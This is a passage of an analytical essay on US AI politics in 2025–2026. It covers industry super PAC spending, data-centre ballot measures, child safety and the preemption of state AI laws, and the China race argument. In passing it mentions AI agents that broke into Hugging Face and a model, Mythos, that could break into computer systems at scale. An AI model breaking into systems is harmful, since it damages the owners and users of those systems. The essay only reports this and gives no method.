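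The industry's money may have beaten Bores, but voters did not have a clear choice on AI, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The result shows that being the best-known advocate of a cause attracts well-funded opponents, but it is not evidence that New York Democrats opposed AI safety.

After the primaries, both networks largely withdrew from competitive races. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Another explanation is that money buys more influence in a low-turnout primary than in a general election, where it competes with the parties' own spending. Backing likely winners in safe seats is also a cheap way to gain the goodwill of future members of Congress.

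The exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the final weeks supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Stan reports that most Republicans whom either network had backed lost, but because it was a very Democratic year, their defeats are little evidence of whether AI money helps candidates. Candidates whom the networks had helped in Democratic primaries did well. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, whom a Public First committee had spent more than $1.6 million supporting, and Jared Moskowitz of Florida, whom Leading the Future had backed, both kept their seats.

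Curi found that the networks' television and digital ads largely avoided AI. A committee that exists to influence AI regulation but advertises on other subjects is deliberately using what Schattschneider called the power of irrelevance. Its donors do not need to win an argument about AI if they can replace a legislator who disagrees with them by raising another subject. Public First did this as well, so people who wanted more safeguards were paying for campaigns that did little to build public demand for them.

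Newer groups tried the opposite approach. Guardrails Alliance, which supports regulation, ran ads in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California against candidates of both parties over their positions on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans in four states over their records on AI. Both groups had an interest in presenting the election as a verdict on AI, and the founder of Guardrails Alliance did so on election night.

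### Three accounts of the same election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, along with offices in places that had seemed out of their reach. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, attributed much of this to AI and described the result as a warning to politicians who align themselves with the AI industry. They pointed to Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", and to Gina Hinojosa, who defeated the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, after calling for an immediate moratorium. Bores told them that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign". On the Republican side, the lobbyist Greta Joynes thought the party's message that America must beat China on AI had failed to persuade voters.

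A second account leaves AI out almost entirely. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was a referendum on Trump and largely a rejection of his policies. Voters who thought the economy was bad, called inflation a hardship or said their finances had worsened backed Democrats. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters in all fifty states. Most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and about four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to Trump. This account explains why Democrats also gained in places without a data centre dispute, and why the ballot measures did so much better than the candidates. Most of Ohio's measures passed by wide margins, while Brown won his seat by 50 percent to 45.

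Reason's Christian Britschgi defended a modest version of the first account. He accepted that it would be silly to credit a landslide to one issue, but argued that voters objected to data centres mainly because of their effect on electricity prices, so anger about them fed the larger anger about the cost of living. He also responded to an awkward claim circulating on social media, that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads had done worse than Democrats who did not. He said that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it hard to gain an advantage from the subject. Democrats may also have used the theme most where they were weakest. None of this establishes whether the ads worked, which would require comparing similar districts with and without a planned data centre, or with and without the ads.

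In the third account, the ballot measures were an ordinary fight over land, like those over landfills and motorways, and the same voters would have rejected an aluminium smelter. Isabel Nissley, who covered the campaign for WVXU, reported that residents were worried about their electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secrecy in developers' dealings with officials. Angela Huffman, who organised against a project in Upper Sandusky, said that she did not oppose AI or development in general.

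The land-use account fits the ballot measures best, and the account of the election as a referendum on Trump best explains who won Congress. But the land-use account goes too far if it denies any connection with AI. Voters who thought AI harmful were more hostile to data centres, and measures that named data centres seem to have done better than measures about large developments. Dislike of technology companies probably connects hostility to AI with hostility to data centres, since corporations were the most common theme of the Facebook and Instagram ads. An election about corporate power and electricity prices can still be about AI in a sense, though not necessarily about AI catastrophe.

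### Limits on buildings and limits on models

People worried about catastrophe had asked for a different remedy from blocking data centres, but the two overlap. Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computing power, and companies need somewhere to put the machines. If enough places refused, development would slow, whatever the voters' reasons. Senator Sanders cited the local votes when he called for a national ban, which would come much closer to a limit on AI itself.

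The measures that passed would do far less. They apply to a building based on its size and power use, regardless of whether it trains a frontier model or stores photographs. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead, and Rogelberg notes that Trenton's ban probably will not affect the four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby. A company that one town turns away can apply to the next, or leave the country. The Cato Institute, which dislikes the restrictions, mentions a $15 billion expansion of Google's data centres in Malaysia. Moving a project there would give the Ohio town's residents what they voted for without stopping the training of the model that worries the researchers.

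Many of the activists had probably never worried about catastrophe, and no pollster followed the same people from 2023 to see whether their demands changed, so it would also be wrong to assume that data centres drew people away from that concern. The local campaigns brought new participants into a conflict about AI, as the signers of the 2023 statement had wanted, but these participants had a demand of their own and can refuse the next compromise. After the election, a data centre industry group offered a voluntary pledge of transparency, investment in communities and no extra strain on local power and water, which a company could keep while training a model that nobody knows how to control.

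## Child safety and the fight over federal preemption of state law

Almost no politician opposes protecting children, so child safety can unite people who agree on little else about AI. In December 2025 the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published objections to a House bill on children's online safety that would have overridden state laws. The objections came from campaigners for parents, Marsha Blackburn, a conservative Republican senator from Tennessee, and the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI training.

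For people who want to prevent a catastrophe, the risk of this alliance is that it will pursue different remedies from the ones they want. Parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death want age checks, the right to sue, and limits on what companion chatbots, which act like a friend or partner, may say to minors. People who fear losing control of AI want companies to test their models, report dangerous incidents, and perhaps limit training. The parents' remedies govern conversations between a finished product and a child, so a company can obey all of them while training a dangerous model that it has not released.

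From 2025, both sets of remedies became part of a fight over federal preemption, where a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. The AI industry and the Trump administration wanted to preempt state AI laws, which by then covered both child safety and frontier AI. Child safety was first an obstacle to preemption and later a concession the administration offered in return for it.

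### Lawsuits, hearings and state laws

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month, and that autumn Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

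More cases followed. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a girl from Colorado who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so the families' claims are hard to prove in court. But each case has a child's name, a product and a company, which makes the harm far more visible than a loss of control that has not happened.

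Public support for protecting children online is broad. Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 81 percent of American adults favoured requiring a parent's consent before a minor could open a social media account. For support to be that high, most people in both parties must have agreed. This agreement on social media contrasts with the wide gap between the parties over how serious the risks of AI are.

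The states acted first. On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that bars companion chatbots from using twelve "unsafe" features with anyone under 18. Among other things, a chatbot may not flatter a child, encourage them to keep secrets, or suggest that it is human or has a personal relationship with them. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* notes that the law does not define flattery. The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots* reports that a local industry group called the wording vague, while Common Sense Media, which advises parents on technology, called it the strongest such bill in the country.

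AP's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) notes that Hochul signed the ban during her re-election campaign and amid growing warnings about existential risk. None of the twelve features relates to that risk, so this looks like a change of remedy. However, New York had enacted a law on frontier AI the previous December, and California has also passed both kinds of law. The remedies can also resemble each other. A California law of September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess a model's risk to children and submit to an independent audit, and campaigners for frontier safety also want audits.

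In those two states, child safety was added to frontier safety without replacing it. Congress is a harder test, because a single federal bill can benefit one group at the other's expense.

### The moratorium and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to get a version through the Senate. The ban would have covered both laws that protected teenagers from chatbots and laws that required safety plans from the developers of frontier models.

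Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reports that lawmakers in both parties, governors, consumer advocates and child-safety groups objected that the moratorium would eliminate state protections before Congress had passed anything to replace them. Shortly before the vote, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety that did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn abandoned it within about a day, saying Congress should not block the states until it had passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill she sponsored that would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

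The attempted compromise shows how an exemption for children could change a vote. In a hypothetical Senate, 45 members want to override all state AI laws, 20 would agree only if child-safety laws were exempt, and 35 oppose any override. A complete override gets 45 votes and fails. One that exempts child-safety laws gets 65, enough to end debate, and it also overrides state laws on frontier AI, though no senator has changed their mind about catastrophic risk. Taking child safety out of the bill would create a majority, the reverse of Adam Clayton Powell's amendment on segregated schools, which divided a majority by adding a subject to a bill.

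In November 2025 President Trump called for a single federal standard, and Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some Republicans proposed a compromise that would let states keep laws shielding children or preventing fraud, but Trump remained opposed to New York's law on frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation and opposed the provision, listed both child protection and long-term risks from frontier models among its priorities. Republican leaders dropped the provision.

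### What the executive order exempted

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that went around Congress. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal officials several ways to act against state AI laws:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court.
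- The commerce secretary must identify "onerous" state laws, and states that have them lose access to part of a federal broadband programme.
- Other agencies must consider making grants conditional on a state not enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national standard for reporting and disclosure by AI developers that would override conflicting state rules.

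The order also directs the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. It has no such exemption for state frontier safety laws, and much of what those laws require is reporting and disclosure.

The order exempts child-safety laws only from the proposed legislation, though many people took it to exempt them altogether. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a group that campaigns against pornography and sexual abuse, pointed out this limit in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI*. Its lawyers warned that the task force could still sue a state over a child-safety law, and that the state could lose hundreds of millions of dollars. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the administration would not target such laws, according to *December 2025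 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

The first big dispute was instead over a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which the order had singled out. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that existing federal law overrides measures like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

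The administration also pressed Republicans in the states. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that combined rules on frontier AI with child protection. It would have required the largest developers of frontier models to publish a public safety plan, and those whose popular chatbots minors were likely to use to have a child protection plan as well. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, so adding child protection did not save the rules on frontier AI. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent.

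### Child safety as a bargaining chip

By March 2026, two attempts to add preemption to unrelated bills had failed. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that House Republican leaders and the administration then hoped to attach it to a package of children's online safety bills that could win support from both parties.

The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes its new protections for children and its demand that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children. In *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (AP, 2026), Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, said the framework read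 like "an attempt to build a larger tent". Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, said the framework failed to hold AI companies accountable "under the guise of protecting children, communities, and creators".

Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, now led an attempt to write preemption into law. Her bill combined it with protections for children, artists and conservative speech. This was only a partial reversal, because in 2025 she had objected to overriding the states before Congress had protected children. In June the White House was negotiating a trade in which Congress would block some state AI laws and pass KOSA, age checks in app stores, and a bill on unauthorised digital replicas of people (Stan 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*).

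Blackburn's office described the preemption in that trade as based on subject matter, so that federal rules would displace only state laws covering the same areas. On that reading, a package about children and deepfakes would have displaced state laws on those subjects but not state laws on frontier AI. If the final package had also covered frontier models, the frontier laws would have been at risk too.

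A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, dealt directly with the state laws on frontier developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this could reach all three state laws. In exchange, the draft offered federal rules on transparency and incident reporting, which one safety group called too weak for the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

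The draft would probably not have preempted state rules on what a chatbot may say to a child, since they concern a model's use and not its development. But a law like California's, which requires developers to assess a model's risk to children, is harder to classify. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, rejected federal preemption as a "non-starter".

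In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of laws the clause targets. The bill would preserve state laws that protect minors. In September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

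### Why the child-safety bills stalled

The child safety bills that were supposed to carry preemption also met opposition. On 5 March a House committee approved the KIDS Act, a package that included a version of KOSA, along party lines (Bloomberg Government, *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress*, 2026). Revisions in June answered some Democratic concerns about privacy and state laws, and on 29 June the House passed the package overwhelmingly. The parties came together once the bill posed less of a threat to state laws, although the privacy changes may have mattered as much.

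The two chambers then disagreed about liability. The House had left out the core of the Senate's KOSA, a duty of care that would legally require platforms to prevent harm to minors. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat and one of KOSA's lead sponsors, called the House version "a blank check to Mark Zuckerberg to exploit children" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, defended the House version as a real protection.

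A Senate committee approved KOSA by voice vote on 5 August, along with three other measures, some of which dealt with AI chatbots. On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Senators had meanwhile introduced at least two bipartisan chatbot bills, one from John Curtis and Adam Schiff and another from Jon Husted and Andy Kim.

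On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general sent a letter urging Congress to pass the Senate's KOSA, which lets states keep stronger protections (Biometric Update, *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*). Their states had recently negotiated a settlement with Meta over harm to young users, worth up to about $17 billion if a court approves it.

### After the elections

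Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That leaves them four votes short of ending debate in the Senate without Republican help, and far short of overriding a Trump veto. The outgoing Congress returned on 30 November with about three working weeks left and government funding set to expire after 11 December, so any AI bill had to compete with the budget for time (Connecticut Public, *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress*, 2026). Bills that do not pass by the end of the session must start again in January.

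Trahan changed her position without waiting for January. On 19 November she released an outline that turned the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal rules would survive and weaker ones would be preempted. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trahan had not published the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork of laws it has now.

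The table shows what the main proposals would do to each kind of state law. It omits the June negotiations over KOSA because they never produced a public text, and the September draft because its treatment of child-safety laws is unclear.

| Proposal | State frontier AI laws | State child-safety laws | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Unenforceable | Unenforceable if they regulate AI; exempt in a short-lived compromise | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
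| Executive order, December 2025 | Open to lawsuits and loss of federal money | Also open to both; exempt only from the proposed legislation | In force |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Overridden if unduly burdensome | Mostly kept | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Probably barred for three years | Mostly kept, depending on the courts | Draft only |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overridden, with federal duties instead | Kept | Under revision |
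| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Kept if stricter than the federal rules | Kept | No full text |

Child-safety bills still have a better chance than most AI legislation of passing under a divided government. The Cato Institute sees restrictions on young people's use of chatbots as one area where Democrats and the White House might agree, though it thinks such laws could harm privacy and free expression. Grande (2026), in *How A Dem-Led Congress Could Shape AI, Kids' Privacy Rules*, expects Democrats to push for limits on children's data and new AI models but to face considerable obstacles.

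### Did child safety protect the frontier laws?

On one reading of these events, child safety relieves the pressure to regulate AI and lets politicians trade away the provisions on catastrophe. Gottheimer came closest to this view when he described the protection of children as a disguise for weak accountability. Chilson saw the same tactic and approved of it. On the other reading, child safety stopped Congress from overriding state laws, so it protected the frontier laws as well. The Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation acted on this view when they campaigned on children and catastrophe together.

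The dates support the second reading for 2025. California enacted its frontier law in September 2025, New York followed in December, and Illinois passed one in 2026. All three came after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, and a ten-year moratorium would have made them unenforceable. Child-safety groups can claim only part of the credit, because governors and consumer advocates also opposed the moratorium, and many conservatives dislike Washington overriding the states on any subject.

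By 2026 the protection was much weaker. Republicans had learned to exempt child-safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act kept state laws on minors while overriding those on catastrophic risk. Some child-safety groups would probably be content with that. When Trump signed his order, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation asked its supporters to tell officials that child-safety laws were not burdensome. The group had opposed barring states from regulating AI, but the administration could meet this request by sparing child-safety laws, even if it attacked every other kind of state AI law.

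Even so, exempting child-safety laws was not enough to win a majority, and no preemption bill had passed by early December 2026. Roy and the state lawmakers objected to preemption itself, and the House and Senate's dispute over KOSA left no child-safety package to attach it to. The charge that politicians traded away protections against catastrophe also fits some proposals better than others. The deal discussed in June would have exchanged KOSA for preemption, with no known provision on catastrophe. Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would replace state rules on catastrophe with federal ones, which may be better or worse depending on how strict they are.

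Fiefia, whose Utah bill had joined the two subjects, now proposes to separate them. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, he said that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He still plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session, and he objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

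## Rivalry with China

Schattschneider suggested in 1957 that nationalism might be the modern world's dominant division, since it had produced the most powerful organisations in history. If it was dominant, he said, it "conditions profoundly the development of all other conflicts". He spent only a few sentences on the idea and did not test it on any cases.

The rest of the address suggests how it might work. Because each side in a conflict has to unite, a contest between countries puts Americans who disagree about taxes, abortion or AI on the same side. Someone losing an argument at home can gain by linking it to the foreign contest, because the people winning the argument then seem to be helping the other country. Opponents of the nuclear freeze did this with the Soviet Union, and opponents of limits on AI now do it with China.

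### How a rival changes the calculation

Suppose a voter thinks that unrestrained AI development carries an expected harm D, and that limits would cost b in lost growth and delayed medicines. If no other country is developing AI, she wants limits when D is greater than b. But if China carries on regardless, a share k of the danger remains whatever the United States does, and a Chinese lead has a cost of its own, c. She then wants limits only when

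(1 − k)D > b + c

If D is 10 and b is 4, she wants limits when there is no rival. With a rival, if k is 0.5 and c is 3, then kD is 5 and b + c is 7, so she opposes limits. She still thinks AI is just as dangerous, but the question has changed from how dangerous it is to who will have it first.

Politicians rarely state these quantities. They talk about c, how terrible a Chinese lead would be, and let the audience assume that k is close to one. This is an effective way to attack a policy indirectly. It also helps companies, which can present a commercial objection to a rule as a defence of the country. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the security frame turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival.

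The argument about rivalry with China is older than the fear of AI catastrophe. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, describes how industry groups invoked the "AI race" to oppose antitrust enforcement and data privacy rules. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore". Because the argument works equally well against merger controls and privacy laws, it has little to do with the merits of any particular rule.

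The same inequality shows when rivalry supports restraint. An agreement that binds both countries brings k and c close to zero, so the voter wants limits again. Anything that slows China alone, such as a ban on chip sales to China, also lowers k and c.

### The race in official and company texts

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order that aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In the Paris speech in which he declined to talk about AI safety, Vice President Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned other governments against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states.

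The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July under the title *Winning the Race*, compared the contest with China to the space race. The plan used the contest to justify both speed and some caution. It advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, but it also called for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, and for government tests of the most capable models for national security risks.

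In December 2025 the executive order against state AI laws said the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), published just before the order, listed the motives for overriding the states as "conservative ideology, cash, and China", which suggests that rivalry alone does not explain the order.

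The companies had used similar language in March 2025, when the government asked for suggestions for the plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A 2017 Chinese government plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by that year. Google wrote that policy decisions would settle a "global AI competition". But by the summer of 2026, Amodei and many employees of the leading laboratories were asking for the means to slow down, so the industry no longer took a single public position.

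Trump did not change his position. On 26 September 2026, the day after his government announced talks with China on the dangers of AI, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". News digests took the quotation from CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

 

At the Shenzhen summit of Pacific countries in November, he went further and opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That objection covers any international rules, including ones that would also bind China. In the same remarks he called AI "almost completely good" and said "we have to be careful".

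### What happens when pollsters mention China

Politicians use the race argument because they expect it to work. America's New Majority Project, a polling group linked to the former Republican speaker Newt Gingrich, had tested it by July 2024, asking the same people the same question twice. At first, 66 percent preferred policies limiting rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred policies allowing it. After the pollsters asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for limits fell to 50 percent and support for rapid development rose to 33 percent.

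The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. If senators moved the same way, a bill with 66 votes, enough to end debate, would drop to 50 and fail. But everyone in the poll heard the China argument, so there was no comparison group, and nobody heard a reply to it. People who are asked the same question again after a pointed argument may also guess which answer the pollster wants. The group wrote in its summary that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions", which is closer to campaign advice than to a research finding.

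A randomised experiment found much less. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 survey report, told all its American respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random. One urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a National Security Council official. Another warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

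Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that risked worsening the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The nationalist article barely changed either answer. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, and the Hawking article had no comparable effect. Since the two warnings were similar, the Musk article's effect may be partly due to the messenger or to chance.

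The nationalist article may have failed because it added little to what everyone had already read about the arms race. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), and many respondents did not think competing with China ruled out cooperating with it. Even so, only 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. The experiment predates ChatGPT and asked about military spending, not rules for companies.

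More recent polls have asked people directly about the trade-off. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In a Fox News poll described by Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' organisations, which has its own interest in regulation.

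These majorities are large, but the wording of the questions inflates them. Hardly anybody will tell a pollster that they oppose caution, and respondents lose nothing by saying they would give up the lead to China. Voters also value that lead. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, a majority wanted to keep it and to slow China's progress. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. People want both safety and the lead, and they choose safety when a question makes them choose.

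Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that few Americans share the assumption behind "staying ahead" of China, which is that the United States already leads in AI. In June 2026 only 12 percent of adults thought the United States was more advanced than China, while 36 percent thought China was more advanced and 33 percent were not sure. Fifty-six percent of people aged 65 and over called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

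The parties differ more over China than they do over limits on AI.

| Answer | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer limits on rapid AI development, before the China prompt (America's New Majority Project) | 66 | 64 | 2 |
| Chinese leadership in AI is a greater safety risk than rapid American development (America's New Majority Project) | 47 | 37 | 10 |
| Do not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI (America's New Majority Project) | 82 | 66 | 16 |
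| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 54 | 34 | 20 |

The first three rows come from the same respondents, who barely divided by party over limits but divided noticeably once the subject was China. Rivalry could therefore lead to capture by party. If a debate about AI becomes a debate about China, Republicans and Democrats have more to disagree about, and Republican leaders have a better chance of bringing their cross-pressured voters back to the party's position.

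Opinion on the AI race with China varies with loyalty to Trump as well as with party. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in May that 54 percent of Trump voters who did not identify with his MAGA movement wanted AI to be safe and well regulated even if China developed it faster. Those who did identify with MAGA, the group most likely to follow the president's cue, split evenly, with 42 percent for safety and 42 percent for beating China with fewer safeguards. The administration defended overriding state AI laws partly by pointing to China, but the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* found that Trump voters opposed overriding them by 43 percent to 25.

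The cleanest test would give a random half of respondents the China argument and then ask everyone about slowing down AI, but none of these studies did this. Together, they suggest that mentioning China can move up to about a sixth of the public away from supporting limits, and that more people would still support limits than oppose them. A shift of that size is large enough to matter in a legislature where 50 votes are too few to pass a bill.

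### Chip controls as a form of restraint

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Companies need these chips in large numbers to train frontier models. The restrictions bind some of the richest American companies, and administrations of both parties have kept them in some form. By the end of 2026 the federal government had done nothing comparable in response to fears of AI catastrophe.

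Rivalry can also lead people who usually distrust regulation to support restrictions. Time reported a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, in which 63 percent of voters, and 73 percent of Republicans, wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. In a small pilot experiment with 199 Americans, Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, found that people were less supportive of the government encouraging a technology if a foreign competitor owned it. For an advanced technology, average support was 3.5 when the owner was domestic and 2.6 when it was a competitor. This restraint is aimed at other countries' technology, and the result doesn't suggest that people would accept it for their own.

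Chip controls have the same limitation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, so a rule about exports to China would not have stopped them. The controls can help only indirectly, by lengthening the American lead. A company with a two-year lead could spend a year on testing and still be ahead, which is why some people who fear catastrophe, including Amodei, support the controls.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. People who want to slow down support the same controls as Bessent, but they would give up some of the lead to do so, while he thinks the country must never give it up. Their alliance will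 last only until somebody proposes such a slowdown.

The controls have also varied with diplomacy. Washington now lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, although Bessent said few orders had come in. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. When asked about his administration's disagreements over how hard to press Beijing, Trump said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*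 reports that in the same week he suggested selling China the more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

### Talks between the two governments

Chip controls have made negotiated restraint harder to reach. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the first official talks on AI risk, held in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The race argument also influenced Chinese officials. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that they naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

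That November the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue and found little interest. He said this changed in the spring of 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model able to break into computer systems on an unprecedented scale, alarmed officials in both capitals.

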